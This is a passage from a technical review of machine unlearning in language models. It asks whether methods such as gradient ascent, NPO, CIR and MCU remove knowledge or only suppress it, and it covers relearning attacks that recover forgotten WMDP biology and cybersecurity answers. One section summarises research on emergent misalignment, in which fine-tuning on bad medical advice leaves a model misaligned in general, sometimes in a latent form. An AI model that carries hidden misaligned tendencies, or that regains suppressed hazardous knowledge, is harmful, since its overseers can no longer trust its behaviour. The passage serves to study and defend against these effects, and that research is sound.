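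Adam can break even the exact bound, because it rescales each entry of the matrix separately. The matrix on the left has rank 2, since its last row is the sum of the others. Keeping only the signs, as Adam's first step nearly does, gives a matrix of rank 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&1\\-1&3&1\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

LoRA limits the rank of the update by design, so a low-rank update in a LoRA run is not evidence that gradient descent favours low rank by itself. LoRA usually starts one of its two factors at zero and the other at ordinary random values. The update therefore starts at zero, but because only one factor has to grow from zero, the ordering effect from small starting values should be weak.

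A low-rank change would also be weak evidence of suppression. A rank-one edit can suppress many answers at once, but one might be enough to remove a single fact too.

### When one step of gradient ascent provably works

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, use implicit bias to prove that GA can succeed. They study a small binary classifier with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Long training on a logistic or exponential loss brings such a network close to a point where its weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples:

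$$\theta\approx\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N(x_i,\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is a label of $1$ or $-1$, and the $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative coefficients. A GA step on example $l$ moves the weights against $y_l\nabla_\theta N(x_l,\theta)$. A step of exactly the right size subtracts that example's term and leaves the others in place.

The theorem guarantees that the weights after GA point in nearly the same direction as weights that approximately satisfy the same conditions for the remaining data. With $m$ examples, the cosine similarity is at least $1-82\epsilon_d/m$, where $\epsilon_d$ measures how far the examples are from orthogonal. Retraining also leads to weights that satisfy these conditions, so Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary for successful unlearning. It isn't sufficient, because a nonlinear network can have many sets of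 weights that satisfy them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that GA reaches the one that retraining would. A linear classifier has only one, and for that case they prove that the result is close to the retrained model.

This doesn't contradict Block and colleagues. With squared error and an exact fit, the gradient is zero, so no step size helps. With a logistic loss, the gradient is tiny but still points in the right direction, so a large enough step can work.

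The theorem's assumptions are strict. For 10 examples and 100 hidden neurons, no two inputs may have an inner product above 0.0000025. Random vectors of length 1 come that close to orthogonal only in about 160 billion dimensions. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since in the paper's experiment with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the outcome got worse as the step size moved away from the prescribed value. But hidden states in language models are often very similar, so subtracting one text's contribution also subtracts some of the others'. Language models also fit their pretraining text much less closely than the theorem requires, and in practice GA takes many steps at a learning rate that isn't matched to each example.

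Even so, the theorem shows that gradient ascent does not by itself force a model to suppress knowledge, because in this setting the gradient of the forget loss points towards removal.

### Comparing solutions by the loss they reach for their size

Since the theory doesn't settle which solution fine-tuning prefers, one can train two rival solutions and compare them. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this for a problem other than unlearning. Fine-tuning a chat model on bad medical advice tends to make it misbehave on unrelated topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers wanted to know why the model becomes harmful in general when it only needs to learn to give bad medical advice.

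Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced the general solution, a model that gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To get the narrow solution, they added a KL penalty that discouraged changes to the model's behaviour on other topics. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They trained both versions as a steering vector (a single vector added to the hidden states), a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 adapter, then ran three tests.

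- **Loss for a given norm.** They rescaled each trained change to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
- **Noise.** They mixed random noise into the trained vectors and matrices. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- **Continued training.** They removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and trained on. The model went back to the general solution.

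The comparison favours the general solution partly by construction, because the narrow model had to satisfy a penalty that the medical loss doesn't include. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that a narrow model must also recognise when a question is medical, and that cross-entropy penalises even rare mistakes heavily. A commenter replied that models are surely good at recognising medical questions. Emergent misalignment may also be weak evidence, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to details of the training data such as response length. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to reach other solutions and found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' account, though it doesn't test the role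 of the norm.

One detail of the experiment looks a lot like suppression. With a weaker KL penalty, some models showed no general misalignment until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained change. The penalty had made the general tendency too weak to show in the answers, but had not replaced it.

Nobody appears to have used the loss-per-norm test to compare suppression with removal. The test would need an unlearned model that has lost the knowledge but whose weights are still near the original's, and such models are hard to make. Because the GA loss has no minimum, the fair comparison would be between the norms at which the two solutions reach the same forget probability with the same retain loss. The continued-training test would be less suitable for this comparison. A model that has lost the knowledge already has a low forget loss, so further unlearning would do little to push it back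 towards suppression.

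## Does suppression come first, and why does removal not follow?

One explanation for suppression is that training first lowers the answer's logit by some short route, and the forget loss is then so low that training stops before it has changed the weights that store the knowledge. This explanation depends on which change happens first, so only evidence gathered during training can test it. A model with two weights shows what gradient descent does in the simplest case and what else would be needed for suppression to come before removal.

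### Two routes to the same logit

Suppose a model chooses between the right answer and one alternative. Let $z$ be the right answer's logit minus the alternative's, so that the answer's probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let

$$z=z_0+a\,u+b\,m$$

The weight $m$ stores the memory, the weight $u$ can suppress the answer, and the constants $a$ and $b$ set how strongly $m$ and $u$ affect $z$. Real models have something like $u$. *Erase or Hide?* describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn during unlearning to suppress the target knowledge while it stays in the model.

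If $g$ is the derivative of the forget loss with respect to $z$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by $-\eta g a$ and $m$ by $-\eta g b$. These changes lower $z$ in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the suppressing weight accounts for 90% of the fall and the memory weight for 10%. Both changes are proportional to the same $g$, so the ratio is the same at every step and for every loss that depends only on $z$. Neither change comes first, because the two weights move together.

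Suppose we start with $z_0=0$, $u=0$ and $m=3$, which gives the answer a probability of 0.95. To lower that probability to 0.01, $z$ must fall by 7.6, from 3 to −4.6. In the process, the memory weight $m$ falls by 0.76, from 3 to 2.24, so 75% of the memory is left. For $m$ to reach zero, $z$ would have to fall by 30, and the answer's probability would then be about two in a trillion.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the extreme case in a toy network. Training changes only the decoder and the bias while the encoder stays fixed, so the network still encodes an attribute even when training suppresses it in the output.

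### When the push ends

A run removes the memory only if the push $g$ lasts long enough. Under GA, $g=1-p$, which grows from 0.05 to nearly 1 as the answer becomes unlikely. NPO multiplies this by the factor $w$ from its gradient formula, and $w$ starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as $p$ falls. With $\beta=1$, NPO's push in this example peaks at about 0.36, when $p$ is near 0.4, and drops to 0.02 when $p$ reaches 0.01. The table gives approximate step counts for plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01.

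| Loss | Steps until the answer's probability is 0.01 | Steps until the memory weight is zero |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 280 | 500 |
| NPO | 780 | 2.5 trillion |

Running NPO ten times as long, for 7,800 steps, still leaves 65% of the memory. The memory weight never stops shrinking completely, but any practical run ends with the memory only partly removed.

GA does bring the memory weight to zero, but by then $u$ has reached −9. If a retained answer depends on $u$ a tenth as strongly as the forgotten one does, its logit has fallen by 2.7, which divides its odds by 15. As GA continues, the memory weight turns negative, which would make the fact harder to learn than if the model had never seen it, and the damage to other answers keeps growing.

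Zhang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget examples. The weights' distance from the original grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. Their TOFU runs on Llama 2 7B are consistent with this. When they unlearned 1% of the authors, GA came closest to the retrained model at the sixth gradient step and then got rapidly worse, with or without a retain loss, while the NPO runs plateaued. These results describe the models' outputs, so they show when the unlearning updates weakened but not how much knowledge was left.

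Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the steps. In the two-route model, this moves both weights equally far, so the split becomes 75% to 25%, and only about 37% of the memory is left when the answer's probability reaches 0.01. The rescaling can also offset the shrinking of NPO's gradient. With the usual settings, however, Adam estimates gradient size by averaging over roughly the last thousand steps, so in a shorter run the large early gradients keep the estimate high and the later steps still shrink.

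### A memory stored in a product of weights

The two-route model can't explain why a suppressed fact is faster to relearn than one the model never stored, because its squared slope is always $a^2+b^2=10$, whatever the values of $u$ and $m$. In feed-forward blocks, the slope does depend on the current weights, because these blocks multiply weights together.

Take a single neuron, with $z=c\,r$, where $c$ is the MLP coefficient and $r$ is the effect of the value vector on the logit per unit of coefficient. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a classifier built this way with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input. With very small steps, the quantity

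$$c^2-H^2r^2$$

stays constant throughout training, where $H$ is the length of the input vector. They derived this for ordinary training, but the loss affects both weights through the same factor $g$, so the result also holds for a forget loss.

In the earlier example, $c=4$, $r=2$ and $H=50$. When unlearning has brought the coefficient down to zero, $r$ has fallen only to 1.998, so the value vector has lost 0.1%. Here suppression comes before removal, and removal doesn't follow because the gradient for the value vector is proportional to the coefficient that training has just lowered. Once a ReLU coefficient reaches zero, neither weight receives any gradient from that text, even under GA.

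Whether suppression comes first depends on the starting values. If the value vector's effect $r$ starts at only 0.05, then $Hr=2.5$ is smaller than the coefficient $c=4$, and $r$ reaches zero while $c$ is still 3.1. In that case, training rewrites what the neuron stores and leaves retrieval mostly unchanged. The patching results of Hong and colleagues fit the case where the coefficient falls first, but the study didn't measure these quantities.

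The product also explains fast relearning. The squared slope of $z$ is $H^2r^2+c^2$, which barely falls, from about 10,016 to 9,984, when unlearning lowers the coefficient $c$ from 4 to 0.5. A neuron that never stored the fact might have $c=0.5$ and $r=0.01$, for a squared slope of 0.5. Real models spread facts over many neurons and mostly use smoother activations than ReLU, so the gap in them must be far smaller.

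Removal could still follow if something limited suppression. Suppose, in the model with $u$ and $m$, that a retain loss resists changes to $u$ but not to $m$. Under GA, $u$ would settle where the retain loss balances GA, while $m$ kept falling. Removal would then follow suppression without any product of weights, but only if retained text doesn't use the memory weight.

### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

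Researchers have studied a similar problem in ordinary training, known as simplicity bias, in which networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that lowers the loss. Tachet des Combes and colleagues identified one mechanism, gradient starvation, in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent the network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrate it with two classes of points on a plane. They trained a small network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of the points. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, although the boundary passed very close to the data.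 Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding weight decay or dropout did not bring back the curved boundary.

Their explanation is that once the horizontal coordinate is enough to classify an example, the example contributes almost no gradient, so the network has little gradient from which to learn the vertical coordinate. Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, for a network that is approximately linear in its weights and is trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay.

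The two-route model has the same property under NPO. With $a=3$, the memory weight loses 0.76 by the time the answer's probability reaches 0.01. With $a=1$, the two weights would share the fall equally, and the memory weight would lose 3.8, more than its starting value of 3. A strong suppressing route therefore protects the memory, because the push runs out before the memory weight has fallen far. Under GA the push never runs out, so starvation can't explain why knowledge survives a long GA run.

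Other parts of the theory don't carry over. The theory concerns features of the data that a network has yet to learn, whereas in unlearning the network has already learned the memory, and the competition is between sets of weights. Pezeshki and colleagues recovered the curved boundary by penalising large logits instead of large weights. This penalty would not change the split in the two-route model, because every loss that depends only on $z$ divides the change between the routes nine to one.

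Simplicity also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. If "simple" just means whichever solution training reached, then "training suppresses because suppression is simpler" is circular. In the theorem, a feature's strength is a singular value of a matrix of gradients, which one can compute before training. In the two-route model, simplicity depends on norm, through how far the logit moves per unit of weight change. Rank is another possible measure, and it can disagree with norm. A weight change of rank 1 and norm 2 is simpler by rank than one of rank 50 and norm 1, but plain gradient descent is biased towards nearby solutions, which favours the one with the smaller norm. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* avoided this circularity by comparing the loss that the emergent and narrow solutions each reached at a given norm.

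### Evidence about order in language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, report a pattern that they call "first suppress, then unlearn". They took the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and evaluated 16 evenly spaced models on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u$$

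On MUSE, verbatim recall of the forget text fell early along the line, and knowledge of its content fell later. On TOFU, word overlap with the forgotten answers improved before forget quality, which compares the model's outputs with a retrained model's. Most of the forgetting happened in a narrow stretch of the line, and before that stretch the models behaved much like the original.

The line is not the path that training took. The two coincide in the two-route model with plain gradient descent, but training in a real network can curve, and it may never have passed near most of the 16 models. Even if it did, the order of the scores could have a simpler cause. A model that gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.999 reproduces the passage word for word 90% of the time. If unlearning lowers each probability to 0.98, the model reproduces the passage only 13% of the time, but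 it still gets a three-token answer right 94% of the time at the same per-token probability. Verbatim recall would then fall first even if all the knowledge weakened at the same rate.

The narrow stretch doesn't show two stages either. In the two-route example, $z$ falls evenly along the line, but the answer's probability is still 0.75 a quarter of the way, 0.31 at halfway and 0.06 at three quarters. Both of Cheng and Amiri's measures also depend on what the model writes, so a late fall in the knowledge score could come from further suppression.

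*RippleBench* (2025) measures accuracy at eight successive checkpoints of unlearning runs on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU. Under ELM it dropped sharply near the target topic and then partly recovered, and under gradient difference some intermediate checkpoints did better than later ones. Because training doesn't always move steadily in one direction, a model's position on a straight line between the starting and final models may be a poor guide to its stage of training. Accuracy alone can't show whether knowledge was suppressed or removed.

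The best evidence that removal can follow suppression comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which fine-tunes models after 200 or 400 steps of unlearning. The paper's method, JensUn, resisted relearning only in the 400-step run, where accuracy on the forgotten facts was 3% after fine-tuning on either unrelated text or the retain set. No other method resisted relearning at either length. The JensUn model had not collapsed, since its answers won 53% of comparisons in the paper's test of general usefulness, where 50% is ideal.

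In a harder test, fine-tuning on the forgotten facts from two of five topics brought accuracy on the other three to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. This test is close to Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, and the result suggests little of the knowledge remained. But without a model that never learned the facts for comparison, it isn't clear whether 15% is low enough to count as removal. Two run lengths are also too few to show when the resistance appeared.

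Unlearning with a higher learning rate does not always erase more knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that at higher learning rates, earlier turns of a dialogue brought back less of the forgotten knowledge. But the models had also become less sensitive to the dialogue in general, so the paper attributes the improvement to rigid behaviour rather than erasure.

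### The order of earlier training

A model's training history also affects how it forgets. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, teaching the three sets of responses in all six possible orders. They then used GA to unlearn one of the harmful wordings and tracked the probability of all three responses through 20 passes over the data.

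Yu and colleagues call forgetting superficial if only the targeted wording becomes less likely, and deep if the other harmful wording also becomes less likely than the refusal. The models began to differ after the fifth pass. Forgetting was deep in the two models that had learned the targeted wording before the other responses, and superficial in the remaining four. All six models had the same algorithm, data and number of steps, so whether forgetting extended beyond the targeted wording depended on the starting weights.

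In the paper's larger experiment, five Llama and Qwen models went through four stages of fine-tuning, with the safety stage in different positions, and then unlearned the refusals they had learned in that stage. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and loss, forgetting was slowest when the safety stage came last. Some versions of the same model diverged even though they had started with nearly identical predictions. In the two-route model, two language models can have the same $z$ but different $a$ and $b$, and the split between the routes then differs too.

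Yu and colleagues also prove that GA drives apart two linear regression models that learned the same data in different orders, and that the gap grows exponentially. The proof uses squared error, whose gradient grows with the error. GA on a language model has a bounded gradient at the logits, so the exponential rate probably doesn't hold there, although the dependence on training history evidently does.

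These results don't measure removal as a relearning test would, and a model that has stopped giving both harmful answers may still hold them in its weights. Yu and colleagues also found that the wording a model had learned last was forgotten superficially, whereas Deeb and Roger found that unlearning removed the most recently taught facts best. The two findings are in tension but don't directly conflict, because Yu and colleagues used GA alone on 40 prompts and compared wordings, while Deeb and Roger used other losses and attacked the model.

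### Relearning at every checkpoint

A direct test would save the weights at many points in a single unlearning run, for example after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, and run the same relearning attack on each copy. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The forget set should contain unrelated facts, some of them held out from the attack, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Each checkpoint would need four measurements:

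- the log-probability of the forgotten answers before the attack, since accuracy changes abruptly even when the logits move smoothly
- accuracy on the held-out forgotten facts after the attack
- the same accuracy for a model that never learned the facts and went through the same attack
- performance on the retain set and on general tasks, before and after the attack

The last measurement would distinguish real resistance from collapse, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* does. Output scores alone would miss other changes too. Cheng and Amiri examined a path between two RMU models along which the forget and retain scores barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage moved from one end of its scale to the other.

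Plotting recovery against the fall in log-probability would distinguish the explanations better than plotting it against the step number. If suppression and removal happen together, recovery should decline gradually from the first checkpoint. If suppression comes first, recovery should stay high while the answers disappear and decline only later, or not at all. The results could still depend on the attack, because a weak attack would miss knowledge that a stronger one recovers.

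The same experiment could test whether the shrinking forget gradient prevents removal by comparing ordinary NPO with a version that rescales this gradient to a constant size. Both would use plain gradient descent, because Adam does its own rescaling. If recovery falls further with the constant-size gradient while general performance holds, the shrinking gradient was part of the cause. If recovery stays high, the obstacle is in the network, as with the neuron whose value vector loses its gradient when its coefficient falls.

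## Does unlearning mostly change directions that forget text shares with other text?

Knowledge may survive unlearning because of the direction in which training changes the weights, regardless of layer. Hidden states from most texts share a few strong directions. If the easiest way to make an answer unlikely is to change the weights along those directions, training will damage something that the forget text shares with nearly all other text and barely change what is specific to the forgotten facts. Fine-tuning on related text would then repair the damage, and could also restore facts that the fine-tuning never covered, as in Deeb and Roger's attack.

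### How unlearning one fact affects others

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting the fact, losing the meaning of "capital", or no longer expecting an answer after "is". They computed the weight update that unlearns this answer in Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so they say that unlearning the first fact disrupts the second 84% as strongly as the first. To first order, this is right if the two gradients have the same length. The 84% is a prediction from the gradients rather than a measured loss of the Madrid fact after training.

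For one weight matrix and one token, the overlap splits into two factors:

$$\cos(\delta_1 b_1^{\top},\,\delta_2 b_2^{\top})=\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)\,\cos(b_1,b_2)$$

An overlap of 0.84 needs high similarity in both the activation $b$ entering the matrix and the gradient $\delta$ arriving at its output, for example $0.95 \times 0.88$. In Sondej and Yang's plots, the activations were very similar across facts, and the gradients somewhat less so.

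The overlap seems to depend more on the wording than on the fact. The update for the Paris fact had a similarity of 0.54 to the update for the same fact in German, 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese. Its similarity to the update for a sentence saying that salt contains sodium was 0.10, higher than for the Portuguese version of the same fact. This is consistent with *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, where sentence structure had a stronger effect than topic. The shared directions may therefore represent sentence structure as much as subject matter.

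### Forgetting before and after other text suffers

If unlearning is reversible because it damages shared directions, forgetting that doesn't harm performance on other text should last. Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, targeting WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They recorded each model's accuracy on those questions when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model on different questions from the same category. This fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that came after the 0.1% point, but it never raised accuracy above the level at that point, so the earlier forgetting lasted.

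Sondej and Yang suggest this explains Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, because those runs could do far more damage to the retain set. But they found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new runs. All 50 runs also used variants of Sondej and Yang's own method, so the pattern might not hold for GA or NPO, which may cause almost no forgetting before the retain loss reaches that limit.

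Damage also builds up over time, so the runs can't fully separate the effect of damaging updates from that of late ones. *RepSelect*, a follow-up by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), found that longer runs forgot more before the attack but kept less of that forgetting after it. But *Unlearning That Lasts* found resistance only in the longer run, so run length alone is a poor predictor of durability.

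### Projecting out the common directions

To reduce the disruption in the Paris example, Sondej and Yang tried freezing individual weights that matter to other facts, using a fact about Rome to choose the weights. The remaining update still disrupted the Madrid fact 33% as much as it unlearned a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Removing whole rows and columns of the update cut this to 5%. Each row corresponds to one entry of the output gradient and each column to one entry of the activation, so the disruption came mostly from particular entries of those vectors.

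Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes directions instead of single entries, because a network can spread one concept over many entries. It works on each feed-forward weight matrix as follows.

1. Run the forget text through the model and store the activations entering the matrix and the gradients arriving at its output.
2. Compute the mean and the main principal components of the activations, and do the same for the gradients.
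3. On the next pass through the text, subtract from every activation its part along the mean and the main components, 24 directions in all. Do the same for every gradient with 36 directions.
4. Multiply the remaining gradients and activations to form the weight update, and recompute the components after each pass.

Removing the shared directions means that forgetting takes a larger weight change, as a small example shows. Suppose the activations for two facts are $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$, and the gradients are $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$. The first entry is common to both facts and the others are specific to one. The updates have a cosine similarity of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. If we remove the first entry from every vector, the updates no longer overlap. But the loss now falls by 1 per unit of weight change instead of 7.1, so the same forgetting takes a weight change about seven times as large. Plain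 gradient descent uses the shared direction because that lowers the loss with less weight change. For the same reason, one small edit can suppress many answers when their hidden states are similar.

CIR also differs from GA in its loss, which pushes the feed-forward outputs on forget text to be orthogonal to the original model's, mostly in layers 6 to 12 of 32. Xiao, Xu and colleagues call this loss MLP Breaking. Sondej and Yang also tried losses on the final logits. With the best of these, the model could no longer recall the answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions.

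They compared CIR with gradient difference and with Circuit Breakers, which makes the hidden states on forget text orthogonal to the original ones. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning on other questions, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best baseline's on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the baselines barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy on the biology questions can fall only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so a ratio of 80 means that the best baseline lowered it by at most about half a point.

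CIR also had a stricter limit on damage. It stopped when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, while the baselines could go to 3%. Under the 0.1% limit, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point. Sondej and Yang say that any forgetting gained past 0.1% is easy to reverse, so the looser limit could hardly help the baselines after an attack, although the paper presents it as a concession to them. Raising CIR's limit to 1% added little durable forgetting.

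*RepSelect* makes a fairer comparison. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method when the KL divergence from the original model on WikiText passed 0.01, and tuned each with 30 trials. Their method takes GA's gradient over the forget set, shrinks its main components and applies the result in a single step. Across three models and five datasets, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after fine-tuning, was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five baselines, which included NPO and RMU. Without the shrinking, the same gradient produced little forgetting within the KL limit.

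They also tested an attacker who knows the method and attacks only the less common directions. On the biology questions with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the answer probability from 0.017 to 0.033, while this attack raised it only to 0.023. The gains were smaller for harmful tendencies than for knowledge. On text about animal abuse, the probability per token fell by about 13% in relative terms.

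### Do attacks change the same directions?

Sondej and colleagues measured what share of each weight change lay in the top 50 principal components of the forget text's activations, counting only the change within the components they analysed. The share was 34% for a short fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for the unlearning baselines and about 6% for their method, which avoids these components by design. The attack and the baselines therefore change some of the same directions. This could be because the attack reverses the unlearning, or because both follow the largest activations.

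The same 50 components account for 36.4% of the variance in the retain text's activations, so changing them disturbs other text. But forget text varies about four times as much as retain text along the top components, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the lowest ones, so the top components are no less specific to the forget set. An experiment that restricted the update to one band of components at a time gives a better reason to avoid them. Updates in the lower bands generally produced more forgetting within the damage limit, and the attack reversed less of it.

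### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, followed individual components through unlearning and relearning. They recorded the output of every feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B on the forget text and computed its principal components $v_k$, with variances $\sigma_k^2$. Write $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ for such an output in the original model, after unlearning and after the attack. For each component they computed a change ratio and a recovery ratio:

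$$\mathrm{Change}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,v_j\rangle|},\qquad \mathrm{Recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle}$$

The change ratio is the component's share of the total change, and a recovery ratio of 1 means the attack reversed all of the component's change. After GA on the cybersecurity questions, a few dominant components accounted for most of the change, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of it. The minor components changed little, and the attack reversed a smaller share of their change. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and for LoRA at four ranks. The recovery ratio is less reliable for minor components, because dividing by a very small change magnifies noise.

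Two theorems offer an explanation. Both apply the neural tangent kernel approximation to hidden states, so a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ shifts the hidden state for text $x$ by $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights. An SGD step of size $\eta$ on a text $x_t$ then changes the hidden state of another text $x'$ by $-\eta J(x')J(x_t)^{\top}g(x_t)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. Xiao and colleagues replace $J(x')J(x_t)^{\top}$ with a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and argue that the gradients $g$ vary most along the same components as the hidden states. It follows that

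$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle^2\right]\propto\sigma_k^2+O(\tau^2)$$

where $\tau^2$ is a small noise term. The replacement is a strong assumption, because it means that a step on one text moves the hidden states of all texts by the same vector, however different they are. A real network responds more to related text, and selective unlearning depends on that.

Change proportional to variance doesn't show that training prefers the dominant components. If unlearning shrank every centred hidden state by a tenth, the mean squared change along component $k$ would be $0.01\,\sigma_k^2$, which fits the theorem exactly, but every component would have shrunk by the same proportion.

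The theorem about recovery matters more for relearning. After $T$ attack steps,

$$\mathrm{Recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

for some positive constant $c$. If an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The proof assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget text, which is plausible when both come from one subject.

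In a linear layer trained on squared error, each gradient step multiplies the remaining weight error along a direction by $1-\eta\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. Repeating this step produces the exponential, and the error shrinks slowly in directions where the inputs vary little. Xiao and colleagues use a similar argument to explain CIR. If the relearning loss is approximately quadratic and CIR removes the directions with the largest activations and gradients, the remaining update lies in directions where the loss has the least curvature, so fine-tuning reverses it slowly.

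Xiao and colleagues also argue that a longer attack may not help. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of a component's variance that texts with the same context have in common. In a batch of $B$ texts, the signal-to-noise ratio along that component is about $\sqrt{B\rho_k/(1-\rho_k)}$. For eight texts, it is 8.5 if $\rho_k=0.9$ and 0.3 if $\rho_k=0.01$. They expect dominant components to be like the first case and minor ones like the second.

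None of this shows that a change along minor components removes the knowledge. The recovery formula describes how fast an attack reverses a change, and the result is the same whether the change erased a fact or hid it. A change along a minor component that only hides a fact could therefore also be slow to reverse.

### The new loss needs gradient projection

Xiao and colleagues build on these results with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which projects the mean and the dominant components out of the hidden states before computing the forget loss. CIR projects them out of the activations and gradients that form the update, so the two methods can be combined. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25% and the original model scores 57.6%. The attack follows Deeb and Roger's test on held-out questions. The original model scores 65.1% on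 MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
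| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

By itself, the new loss, MCU, lowers accuracy after the attack by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. CIR lowers it by 18.6 points for MLP Breaking, and adding MCU lowers it by another 5.6. MCU's dependence on CIR makes sense, because a loss that excludes the dominant components still produces a weight update from ordinary activations, which are large along the shared directions. On one other dataset, about the years of historical events, MCU by itself did more, lowering RMU's accuracy from 64.3% to 54.9%.

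Methods without CIR damaged the model much more, raising the WikiText loss by 10% to 21%, while those with it raised the loss by less than 1%. As in Sondej and Yang's comparison, this makes it hard to separate the effect of where the update goes from the effect of how much it damages the model. The 31.6% result is the best for MCU but not the best overall. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware training gave 28.5%, although it did worse than MCU on the other two datasets.

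Two controls isolate the effect of removing the dominant components. In the first, Xiao and colleagues kept MLP Breaking with CIR, but instead of the top components they removed either 32 middle-ranking components or 32 random directions from the hidden states before computing the loss. Accuracy after the attack was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone, while removing the top components lowered it to 31.6%. The second control compared checkpoints of CIR with and without MCU that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. After the attack, accuracy was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it.

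### Models in which forget and retain text overlap less

This account can also be tested by changing the model instead of the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. For part of the training, they let biology articles update only a small set of weights. The longer they did this, the further apart the final hidden states for biology and other text became. They then unlearned biology with methods that did not use the location of that small set of weights.

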